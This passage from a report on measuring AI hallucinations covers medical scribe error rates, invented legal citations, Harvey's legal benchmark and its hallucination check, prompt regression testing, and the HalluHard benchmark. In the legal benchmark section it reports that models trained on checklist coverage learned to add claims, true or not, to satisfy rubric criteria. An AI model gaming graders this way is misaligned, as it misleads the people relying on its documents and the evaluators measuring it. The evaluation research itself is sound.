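Studies of scribes in use mostly measure time and workload. In an Oxford hospital pilot, for example, 87% of users saved time on administration, according to Digital Health's *NHS pilot of AI scripting tech reduced admin time* (2026).

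In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) measured errors in notes drafted by an AI scribe. During a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024, 31 doctors used the scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts from their own appointments. They reported omissions in 18% of the rated drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. About 5% had an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a wrong dose or a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

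As in the Tortus study, hallucinations were less common than omissions but more dangerous. The doctors gave one of the two highest harm ratings to 9 of the 41 hallucinations and 7 of the 64 omissions. The error rates are probably too low, because the doctors were volunteers working from memory, without a transcript, and they counted an omission only if they would have included the fact themselves. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also relied on clinicians auditing their own notes, and found that both kinds of error were infrequent.

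*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared notes with transcripts more strictly and found more errors. Three commercial scribes wrote 565 notes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations, and AI reviewers checked them. About 31% of the notes had at least one failure that survived an attempt to refute it. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations that could not have taken place because the consultations were by telephone. Excluding invented names and dates, which a scribe with access to the patient's record might have avoided, the figure was 25%.

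The reviewer's instructions greatly changed the result. On a sample of 115 notes, a model flagged 28% when told to reject any doubtful error and 97% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The 11.5% from California and the 1.47% from Tortus therefore don't show that one scribe is better than the other. Comparisons between Tortus's own prompts are safer because the doctors applied the same rules each time.

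None of these studies measured how many errors remained after a doctor had signed the note. *One note in three* explains that in Great Britain, a scribe that only summarises consultations does not count as a medical device as long as a clinician reviews the summary. Yet the doctors in California left unchanged 15% of the drafts for which Taylor and colleagues had editing data. Some of these needed no changes, but nobody knows how many. Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* reports that none of the scribes approved in Ontario requires a doctor to confirm that the note is accurate.

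*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) argues that omissions are the harder error to catch in review, because the doctor has to remember what the patient said. That is plausible, but the closest evidence suggests that doctors miss most errors of both kinds. In a study cited by Fox and colleagues, doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The doctors caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each.

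## Legal work: invented cases and a rubric that missed them

A lawyer who asks an AI tool for research often hasn't read the cases it cites, whereas a doctor checking an AI scribe's note was at the consultation. Checking the tool's answer can therefore take the lawyer nearly as long as doing the research. A tool that never invented anything would save much more time, and by 2024 several companies were advertising something close to that.

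### "Hallucination-free" citations

The legal publisher LexisNexis promised that its research assistant, Lexis+ AI, would give "hallucination-free" linked citations. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, wrote that its assistant did not make up facts. Such tools search a database of real legal documents, and a language model then answers from what the search finds.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these tools with just over 200 questions in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), which the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published in 2025. Some questions called for ordinary legal research, some concerned one state's law or a recent change in the law, and some asked for a simple fact about a case. Others had a false premise, such as a question about why a judge dissented from a decision she had joined.

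The researchers called a response correct if it was accurate and relevant to the question, and grounded if its key claims cited legal sources that supported them. They counted a response as a hallucination if it was incorrect or cited a source that did not support the claim, so a true statement of the law that cited the wrong case would count as one.

Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4, which had no legal database, hallucinated on 43%. These rates are shares of all questions, which makes Ask Practical Law AI look better than it was. It refused or answered incompletely on more than 60% of the questions, so over 40% of its complete answers were hallucinations.

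LexisNexis said that it did not promise perfection, only that the linked citations would be free of hallucinations. A link to a real case would meet that standard even if the case had nothing to do with the sentence beside it. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* found that LexisNexis later changed "hallucination-free" to "trustworthy" in the title of the post. One lawyer had quoted the original promise to a court to explain relying on the tool, and was fined $3,500.

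LLRX also calls the Stanford study outdated and says legal tools are now much better. That is very likely right, but the article gives no current error rates. In February 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared four legal tools with a group of lawyers, and Harvey's tool came first. LexisNexis withdrew from the report, according to Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores*. If companies can withdraw tools that do badly, published results will make the industry look better than it is.

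Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT and checked over 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were invented or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version in 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one such error at the lower rate and 74% at the higher one. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and those cases are less famous and therefore harder to check.

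### Three tests for one citation

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson give this example of a bad citation: "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". The case should be at page 348 of volume 995 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series, with the relevant passage on pages 352 and 353. The parentheses give the court, which is the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit (which includes New York), and the year. Checking the citation properly takes three tests.

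**Does the case exist?** A program can look up the volume and page. Here it finds a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, which concerned asbestos. The program must also compare the case names, because otherwise it would accept any citation whose volume and page lead to a real case. CourtListener, a free database run by the non-profit Free Law Project, can check every citation in a brief against the more than 18 million it holds, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

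This method is similar to the exact checkers used in mathematics, except that a database can be incomplete. The Princeton test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them as hallucinations. GPT-5 searched other sources more often and wrongly flagged 25%.

**Does the case support the point?** Suppose the lawyer corrects the name to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The citation now passes a lookup, but the case is about asbestos and is unlikely to support an argument about grand juries. A program can check a quotation word for word, but someone has to read the case to judge whether a paraphrase is accurate. Language models can help, though *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that they accept citations to the right case but the wrong page.

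A lawyer can also get past a quotation check without fixing the error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*. Opposing lawyers complained that a brief revised with AI contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

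A brief can cite a real case for the rule it established and still misstate current law, because the case may have since been overruled. *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) established that courts should defer to a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. A model that learned from decades of text applying *Chevron* could easily present it as current law.

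Lawyers use a citator to check whether a decision still stands. It records how later courts have treated each decision. The established citators require a subscription, and CourtListener doesn't yet have one. Free Law Project (2025) began building a free version by testing whether AI could recognise when one Supreme Court opinion overrules another, using 149 confirmed examples among about 1,000 records. Hicks reports that in a test by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that relied on set-aside decisions.

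An AI agent with search tools can attempt the first two tests together. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in excerpts from old appellate briefs and added some passages, written by language models, that misdescribed cases. GPT-5 found 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented cases, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. Page numbers are often available only in commercial databases, so a better model would still miss some of these errors.

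Only 41% of the passages GPT-5 flagged were planted errors, compared with 76% for Claude Code with Opus 4.8. But GPT-5 found 84% of the planted errors, and Claude Code found 63%. Half of the brief excerpts contained a planted error. A careful lawyer's brief has far fewer errors, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. Either agent would be useful for deciding which citations to read first, but a lawyer can't rely on a brief just because an agent flagged nothing.

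### Full marks for a false memo

In May 2026 Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark, which tests whether a model can produce whole legal documents, such as memos and revised contracts, from a folder of files. A grader checks each document against a rubric, which is a list of pass-or-fail criteria.

LawSites (2026) describes an example task in which a buyer acquires a fictional software company for $458 million. The model has to find the change-of-control provisions, which are clauses that give the other party to a contract certain rights if the company is sold, and then write the buyer's team and board a memo on the risks. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues hidden in the files. The memo passes only if it meets all 57.

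Suppose a memo covers all nine issues correctly and adds that the company's largest customer has consented to the sale in writing. The files contain no such consent. If none of the 57 criteria covers that claim, the memo gets full marks. The buyer's lawyers may then fail to ask for the consent, and the customer could cancel after the sale.

A checklist of required content gives no credit for leaving out falsehoods. Adding a sentence can satisfy another criterion but seldom causes the memo to fail one, so the checklist rewards a model for including everything that might be required, true or not. Wang and colleagues found that models trained only on checklist coverage did this.

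Harvey could add a criterion such as "does not claim that the customer has consented", but nobody can list every falsehood a model might invent. To catch them, a grader has to start from the finished memo and compare its claims with the files. A good eval for this kind of work needs both this check and the reverse one, for omissions.

### Checking the documents for added falsehoods

Artificial Analysis, which runs the AA-Omniscience ranking, launched its own version of Harvey's benchmark in July 2026. It used 120 private tasks and did not check separately for hallucinations. Claude Fable 5 came first, meeting 93.6% of the criteria and passing 14.2% of the tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026).

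The company later worked with Harvey on version 1.1, which gives a task no credit if the document contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* attributes the change to Harvey's studies, in which legal experts compared pairs of otherwise comprehensive documents and hallucinations were a main factor in their preferences.

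The check first has a language model list statements in the document that may be false, with evidence from the files. A second pass then re-examines each statement, dismisses those it doesn't find to be errors, and grades the rest as material or minor. Minor errors don't affect the score. Three other judges grade the document against the rubric, and the task's score is the share of those three who find that the document meets every criterion.

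In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* ranked OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 first, with a score of 20.8%. The model met 94.4% of the criteria. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0%, the most of any leading entry, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored only 8.9%. If the ranking had used the share of criteria met, Muse Spark 1.3 would have placed above Astra for Law.

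Artificial Analysis warns that the two versions' scores are not comparable because it also changed the tasks, criteria and judges. Vals AI runs Harvey's benchmark without the hallucination rule, so comparing its results with Artificial Analysis's gives a rough idea of the rule's effect. The table shows the share of tasks passed in each company's test.

| Model | Vals AI, no hallucination rule | Artificial Analysis, with the rule | Material hallucinations per task |
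| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Qwen4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.1% | 11.1% | 0.05 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

The first three models score about half as high with the rule as without it, while the two GPT models score almost the same, as expected from their hallucination counts. Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't fit the pattern. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* cautions against comparing its results with those of Artificial Analysis, since the two companies use different judges and software. Differences of a few points mean little, but the fall for the first three models is probably too large to come from differences in set-up alone.

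The hallucination counts may be biased in favor of OpenAI's models, because the checker, GPT-6 Sol, is also an OpenAI model. Artificial Analysis chose it after comparing alternatives. Among the top 15 entries, OpenAI's models have between 0.03 and 0.09 material hallucinations per task, and everyone else's have between 0.36 and 1.68. OpenAI's models may hallucinate less, or GPT-6 Sol may misread contracts in the same way they do and so miss their mistakes. Artificial Analysis found minimal bias of this kind among the three rubric judges, one of which is also GPT-6 Sol, but that result covers rubric grading, not the hallucination check. Publishing counts from a second checker made by another company would help settle the question.

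The check also skips citations to cases, statutes and legal doctrine, because it compares the document only with the files for the task. A memo could cite an invented case and still get full marks. An automatic citation lookup would catch many invented citations.

### The cost of all or nothing

Artificial Analysis argues that requiring every criterion reflects the high standard of professional legal work. The rule is extremely sensitive to small errors, however. The rubrics in version 1.1 have between 44 and 90 criteria, with a median of 55. If a model meets each criterion independently with the same probability, its chance of passing a task is:

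| Chance of meeting each criterion | 44 criteria | 55 criteria | 90 criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| 99% | 64% | 58% | 40% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 95% | 91% |

A model's score depends heavily on how finely the rubric's author divided the work into criteria. Misses tend to cluster in the same documents, so actual pass rates are higher than they would be if misses were independent. In Vals AI's test, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria and passed 27% of the tasks, about twice the rate expected for 55 independent criteria.

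Grading mistakes have the same effect. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a perfect document meets, the document has a 58% chance of passing a 55-item rubric. Averaging three judges makes the score steadier but doesn't raise it, because each judge still fails the document 42% of the time.

Harvey removed 17 faulty criteria from the private tasks after finding that no model could meet them. If each was in a different task, even a perfect model could have passed at most 86% of the 120 tasks. Under partial credit, they would have lowered its score by only about a quarter of a percentage point, because there were roughly 6,600 criteria in total.

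An all-or-nothing score also gives developers little help in improving a model. In July, 13 of the 28 models passed no tasks, although most models met a majority of the criteria. Under the hallucination rule, a document with one material falsehood likewise scores the same as a document with ten. A net score that deducts points for each falsehood, as AA-Omniscience does for wrong answers, would reflect partial improvements, but someone would have to decide how many met criteria make up for one falsehood.

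Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of criteria met, the number of hallucinations and the share of tasks with at most one or two missed criteria. A developer should probably use these during development and keep the strict score for deciding whether anyone could send the work out unreviewed. Neither leaderboard includes lawyers' results, so a score of 20.8% doesn't show that models do this work worse than lawyers. The other 79% of documents may still be useful to a lawyer who will revise them.

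### More than 2,300 court cases

The best-known evidence of legal hallucination comes from the courts. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the judge and the opposing side questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

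Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar, maintains a database of legal cases involving AI hallucinations. He had identified 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most involve fake citations, but some involve other invented material.

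A case enters the database only if a model invents something, the person using it fails to check, and a court notices and writes about it. Suppose people use AI for 10,000 filings, 5% of the drafts contain an invented case, 20% of those go unchecked, and courts document half of the unchecked ones. That produces 50 entries. If filings triple and the models' error rate halves, there will be 75 entries. The increase would look like a growing problem with the models even though they had become twice as reliable.

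The database therefore can't provide a model's error rate. Nobody knows how many filings people write with AI, and courts often don't know which tool someone used. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in October 2026, and only 117 listed a tool. Another 885 US entries involved people representing themselves, who often can't afford the commercial databases that lawyers use for checking. The entries do show that someone filed the material without checking it properly. A simple lookup would have exposed the fake cases in *Mata*, regardless of how often ChatGPT invented cases in 2023.

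Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. That is plausible, but the count would also fall if lawyers became more careful or judges stopped writing about every fake citation.

Some of the decline may also disappear as he finds more cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported his total as 712 in late December 2025, and it has since grown by 1,622. The quarterly figures for 2026, including 117 so far in the fourth quarter, add up to 1,390, so more than 200 of the added cases are apparently from earlier years. Checking every citation in a random sample of filings would give a more reliable trend. It would also catch real cases cited for points they don't support, which judges are less likely to notice than cases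 that don't exist.

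## Changing a prompt: regression tests for an application

Most companies that build on a language model can't retrain it. They can change only the prompt, the document search, the checks on the output, and the choice of model. These changes are quick to make, but fixing one fault often causes another. Husain compares the early work on Lucy, Rechat's assistant for estate agents, to a game of whack-a-mole. A regression is a failure in something that used to work, and a regression test is an eval that developers rerun after each change to catch such failures.

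### From "accurate" to four checks

Commey (2026), in *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*, describes the work as a cycle of four steps. Take the appliance maker whose chatbot answers from its manuals:

1. Define. The team writes down what a good answer is.
2. Test. It puts a golden set of questions to the chatbot and scores the answers.
3. Diagnose. It reads the failures and sorts them by cause.
4. Fix. It changes the prompt, the search or the model, then reruns the whole set, since the fix may have broken answers that were fine before.

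"Answers must be accurate" is too vague to test. For this chatbot it could become four checks:

| Property | Example of a failure | Grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The retrieved pages support every factual claim | The bot mentions a self-cleaning mode that is on none of the pages | LLM judge |
| Numbers and dates match the manual | The bot gives a three-year warranty where the manual gives two | Mostly a program |
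| Each citation leads to a passage that supports the claim | The bot cites the page on cleaning for a warranty term | A program for whether the page exists, an LLM judge for whether it supports the claim |
| The bot declines if the manuals don't contain the answer | The manual doesn't cover use at high altitude, but the bot says the oven will work there | A program that looks for a refusal |

The last check needs questions that the documents can't answer. In an example from Commey, a customer asks whether a software company's business plan includes single sign-on. The retrieved page lists only shared workspaces and priority support, yet the bot says yes. The test set also needs similar questions that the documents do answer, to catch needless refusals.

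Commey recommends a golden set of 50 to 200 cases, including pairs of questions that look alike but have different answers, such as how to return a damaged item and how to return one the customer no longer wants. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures a good start. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning the set whenever the model, the prompt or the search ranking changes, or the documents change substantially. It compares the old and new answers by which rules they break rather than by their wording.

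### Five prompts and two small models

Commey tested what happens when a developer adds well-meant general advice to a prompt. The experiment used two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and three sets of 30 tasks. In the extraction tasks, the models had to return details such as an invoice total in JSON, a format that other programs can read. In the document tasks, they had to answer questions from a supplied text, with citations. In the instruction tasks, they had to follow rules such as an exact number of bullet points. Simple programs graded the answers, and an answer passed only if it met every check.

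The baseline prompt contained little besides the task instructions. Commey then added four things to it, one at a time: a short reminder to follow instructions, a list of generic rules after the user's request, a full "improved" system prompt, and general advice worded to avoid conflict with the task. The table gives the number of passes out of 30.

| Model and task | Baseline | Reminder | Generic rules | Full system prompt | Compatible advice |
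| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama, documents | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen, documents | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

The generic rules cut Qwen's passes on document questions from 26 to 9 and raised its passes on extraction from 4 to 22. Stricter output instructions, in the last two columns, made extraction work for both models. A team that used Qwen and tested only extraction would have chosen the full system prompt, which lowered Qwen's passes on document questions from 26 to 16.

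Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 is too large to be chance. Even if 21 cases got worse and 4 got better, which is the split most consistent with chance, coin tosses would produce a result that uneven less than once in a thousand tries. Llama's fall from 19 to 16 could easily be chance.

The programs checked for citation markers, expected words and the right form of refusal, so the fall to 9 should not be read as 17 more hallucinations. A correct answer fails if its marker is missing, and an invented detail goes undetected in an answer that has the marker and the expected words. Commey describes these results as a proxy and does not claim that they measure whether the sources support the answers.

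The extraction results also depend heavily on one detail of the pass criterion. In an earlier version of the paper, Llama passed all 20 extraction tasks with the baseline prompt and 18 with the "improved" one. The later version has 30 tasks, including those 20, and Llama passed none of the 30 with the baseline and 28 with the full system prompt. This is probably because the earlier checker accepted JSON with other text around it, while the later one rejected any response that wasn't pure JSON. The baseline prompt is adequate for extraction only if the company's software can strip out the extra text.

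The experiment has other limits. The same person wrote the tasks, the prompts and the checks. Some of the cases are variations on a template, so the 30 cases contain less information than 30 unrelated questions would. Repeating them wouldn't help much, because when Commey ran every case five times in the earlier version, the outputs were identical. Larger models may respond differently to the same additions.

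### What a clean result on 30 questions shows

Suppose a chatbot answers all 30 questions in a golden set without a hallucination. If it hallucinates on a share p of all questions, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% standard:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

A perfect score on 30 questions can't rule out a chatbot that is wrong almost one time in ten. For larger sets, the upper limit on the error rate is close to 3 divided by the number of questions. Commey's tables give a higher limit of 11.4% for a perfect score on 30 questions because they use a two-sided interval.

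| Questions, all passed | Highest compatible error rate | Chance of catching an error that affects 1% of answers | Chance for 0.1% of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 10% | 1% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | 3% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Nearly 100% | 95% |

Suppose the appliance maker's chatbot invents a warranty term in one answer out of 500. At 10,000 questions a day, it would make 20 false promises daily, yet a test of 200 typical questions would miss the problem about two times in three. Anthropic's *Eval-driven agent development* (2026) describes a workshop in which a 10-case eval determines whether a new version can be released. Ten cases are enough to teach the method and catch gross failures, but they give almost no protection against rare hallucinations.

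Comparing two prompts takes even more questions. Commey's rule of thumb is 400 to 600 questions per prompt to reliably detect a five-point difference in pass rate. That is about right for pass rates above 90%, but near 50% it takes closer to 1,600. Detecting a fall in the hallucination rate from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 questions per prompt. Using the same questions for both prompts reduces these numbers, often by a lot. If a change breaks 6% of the answers and fixes 1%, about 220 shared questions are enough. Anthropic notes that a single change often has a large effect early in development, so small sets are more useful then.

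Small sets also raise false alarms. A chatbot that gets each question right 95% of the time has a 79% chance of failing at least one of 30, so a rule that blocks a release after any failure would block most harmless changes. *CASPER* (2026) therefore follows earlier research in tracking groups of related cases. If the 30 questions form three groups of ten, the same chatbot has only about a 3% chance of failing three or more questions in at least one group, so three wrong answers about warranties are a much better reason to stop a release than a single wrong answer on any topic.

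When hallucinations are rare, a team can fill the golden set with questions likely to cause them, such as those the manuals don't answer. The pass rate then no longer estimates how often customers get a false answer, but the set is much more likely to expose a bad change. Where an exact check exists, such as looking up part numbers, the team can run it on every answer instead of a sample.

### Evals first or error analysis first?

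Teams also disagree about when to write the tests. An article from the publisher O'Reilly recommends "evaluation-driven development", in which tests guide every decision from the start. It argues that without tests, a team tries one prompt after another, keeps whatever seems better, and never gets past a promising demo. Anthropic adds that writing tests early forces a team to decide what it wants. Two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about an unusual case until a test settles it. A team that waits has to work out its criteria from a product that is already running.

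Husain and Shankar (2025) answer "Generally no" to the question *Should I practice eval-driven development?* They argue that conventional software fails in fairly predictable ways, but a language model can fail in so many ways that tests written in advance mostly cover errors the team has imagined. They recommend starting with error analysis, which means reading real outputs and noting what went wrong, then writing tests for the failures that matter enough to justify the effort.

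*A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) gives an example from Nurture Boss, which makes an AI assistant for the apartment rental business. The team wrote notes on dozens of conversations, and a language model sorted the notes into types of failure. Three types accounted for over 60% of the problems. One was errors with dates, in requests such as booking a tour "two weeks from now". After the team wrote tests for dates and worked on the failures, the success rate on these requests rose from 33% to 95%.

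A ready-made hallucination score might well have missed this problem, which supports Husain's case for reading conversations first. However, the figures come from a consultant's account of a client, and they don't show how much of the gain came from the tests rather than from discovering that dates were a problem.

Husain and Shankar allow an exception for constraints where the team knows exactly what success looks like, such as never mentioning competitors. This exception seems to cover a good deal of hallucination. A team can know without reading any conversations that a support chatbot shouldn't invent warranty terms or answer questions its manuals don't cover, though it has to read them to learn, for example, that most of the wrong answers are about one oven model.

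The two camps disagree less in practice than in their slogans. O'Reilly's main example, a composite of several clients, is a startup whose app answers students' questions. The startup generated about 50 questions, had experts mark the app's answers as helpful or not and explain why, and later built its test set from the answers experts had accepted among 100 interactions. Husain recommended in 2024 that teams use a language model to write test questions before a product has users. In both approaches, someone reads the system's answers before most of the tests are written. A sensible order is to write tests for the few known constraints first, then base the rest on observed failures.

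### Criteria that change during grading

Reading outputs also changes people's minds about what a good output is. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2024), nine practitioners built an eval for a model that picked out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. They used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes a grader for each while the user marks outputs as good or bad.

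Five of the nine participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, or reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two of them began with the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke it, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before grading outputs. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

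The participants also meant different things by the same words. All nine had a criterion against hashtags in the output. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out altogether, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both the same grader, which searched for the symbol and so matched only what the second participant wanted.

The study was small, with nine people working on a task that was not their own, and a team that knows its own product may have firmer criteria. But Husain saw the same thing at the software company Honeycomb, where a colleague grading database queries realised he had been inconsistent about unusual cases.

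Criteria drift can come from learning what matters, but it can also weaken the standard. If the appliance maker relaxes "the manual supports every claim" to "the manual supports most claims", the chatbot's score will rise even if the chatbot hasn't improved. The team can guard against this by saving old outputs and regrading them whenever the criterion changes, so that it always compares versions by the same criterion.

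Developers often need domain experts to tell them what a good answer is. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on 12 weeks inside a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. Teaching experts wrote example conversations and helped develop the grading criteria. The experts tired of repetitive tasks, and their limited knowledge of AI made it hard to design criteria. The team eventually combined grades from experts, developers and an LLM judge.

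Husain recommends letting such experts write and revise the prompts themselves, since prompts are ordinary English. That may work better than asking them to write criteria from scratch. Marking actual answers and explaining each verdict probably suits them best, because they can use what they know without having to predict how a model will fail. The doctors who marked errors in AI-written clinical notes worked this way, and their findings led to prompts that produced notes with far less left out.

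### When the grader changes

A score can also change because the grader has changed. *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (Nguyen and Ghose, 2026) describes this risk for a company that replaces its LLM judge, perhaps because of a new supplier policy. If the new judge is stricter, features that used to pass may fail even though nobody has changed them.

Nguyen and Ghose, of the software company Salesforce, had four models grade the same summaries from 1 to 5 for qualities such as coherence. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured agreement as 1 minus the average difference between two judges' scores. With ordinary grading prompts, agreement averaged 0.84, which means that two judges differed by about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. If a release requires a score of at least 4, a difference of that size could decide whether many cases pass.

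Their method replaces the single grading prompt with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A small statistical model, trained on human scores, then turns the answers into a grade. Agreement rose to 0.96, or a difference of about 0.16 points. It stayed high for a judge whose answers were not used in training.

Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong, as they would if they all gave every summary a 3. When Nguyen and Ghose used only the share of "yes" answers as the score, the grades for coherence were further from human ones than those from the ordinary prompt. Adding the trained model made the grades more accurate than the ordinary prompt's for all four qualities. They tested the method on only one set of summaries, and it needs human scores for training. A simpler precaution is to keep the judge fixed while comparing prompts and, if the judge has to change, to have both judges grade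 the same old outputs.

### Monitoring after release

Customers ask things that no golden set anticipates. Commey recommends running the same checks on live answers as on the golden set and investigating when the results diverge. This works for checks that need no answer key, such as those on support and citations. A busy chatbot produces 3,000 answers in a few hours, which is enough to reveal quite rare errors. Someone has to read a sample of the flagged answers to rule out false alarms.

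A prompt change at Anthropic illustrates how a regression gets past testing. Its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy, so Anthropic told Claude Code, its programming agent, to keep the text between actions to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and Anthropic released the change on 16 April 2026.

Users had been complaining since March that Claude Code had got worse, at first because of two earlier changes. While investigating, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evals. One eval showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. So an eval that could detect the problem was available four days after the release, but Anthropic had not relied on it beforehand.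 A drop of this size is hard to detect with a small set of tasks. Reliably telling 77% from 80% takes about 2,900 tasks per version if the two versions get different tasks.

One of the earlier changes contained a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's record of its own reasoning, which made it forgetful. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and staff use, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Anthropic says user reports made it possible to find and fix the problems. Such reports help less against hallucinations, which users often don't notice.

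Anthropic now runs a broad set of evals on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and releases riskier changes gradually. A gradual release limits the damage but slows detection. If the appliance maker used a new prompt for 5% of its 10,000 daily questions, an error in one answer out of 500 would reach about one customer a day instead of 20. The team would need about three days of traffic to have a 95% chance of the error occurring at least once.

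When monitoring reveals a new kind of failure, the team can add it to the golden set, along with a few variations. The team also needs to keep the old cases up to date. If the company extends its warranty from two years to three and nobody updates the expected answers, the test will mark correct answers about the warranty as wrong.

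## Long conversations and repeated questions

In most golden sets, the model answers each question once, in a fresh conversation. But people ask chatbots follow-up questions, and thousands of them may ask the same thing on different days. A model that does well on single questions could still make a mistake later in a conversation, or give a wrong answer to a question it has previously answered correctly.

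Scores on single questions can be close to perfect. With web search, GPT-5-thinking answered 95% of SimpleQA's short questions correctly. Without search, GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) cite both figures in *HalluHard* as reasons for building a harder test, on which GPT-5-thinking had a hallucination rate of 65% without search.

### Three answers, with a citation for every claim

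HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from the Stanford study of "hallucination-free" research tools. Each conversation has three rounds:

1. The model answers the opening question, with instructions to cite a source for its factual claims.
2. A second language model, playing the user, reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question.
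3. The model answers, and the simulated user asks one more question.

Outside programming, a grader then samples five claims from each answer, finds the cited sources and reads their full text where it can, including PDFs. A claim passes only if the source exists as cited and supports the whole claim. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper. But according to that paper, the answers to SimpleQA's questions should not change over time. A program that only checked that the cited paper exists would have passed this claim.

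The standard is strict enough that a rate of 65% doesn't mean 65% of the claims were false. In law, for example, a wrong year or page number is enough to fail a citation, even if the statement beside it is true. In programming, a whole answer fails if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist, so the overall average mixes rates per claim with rates per answer.

Two postgraduates checked the grader on more than 120 claims about research papers. Its verdicts matched theirs 97% of the time on whether the reference was right and 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. This agreement is high enough to trust a 20-point gap between two models, but not a gap of two or three points.

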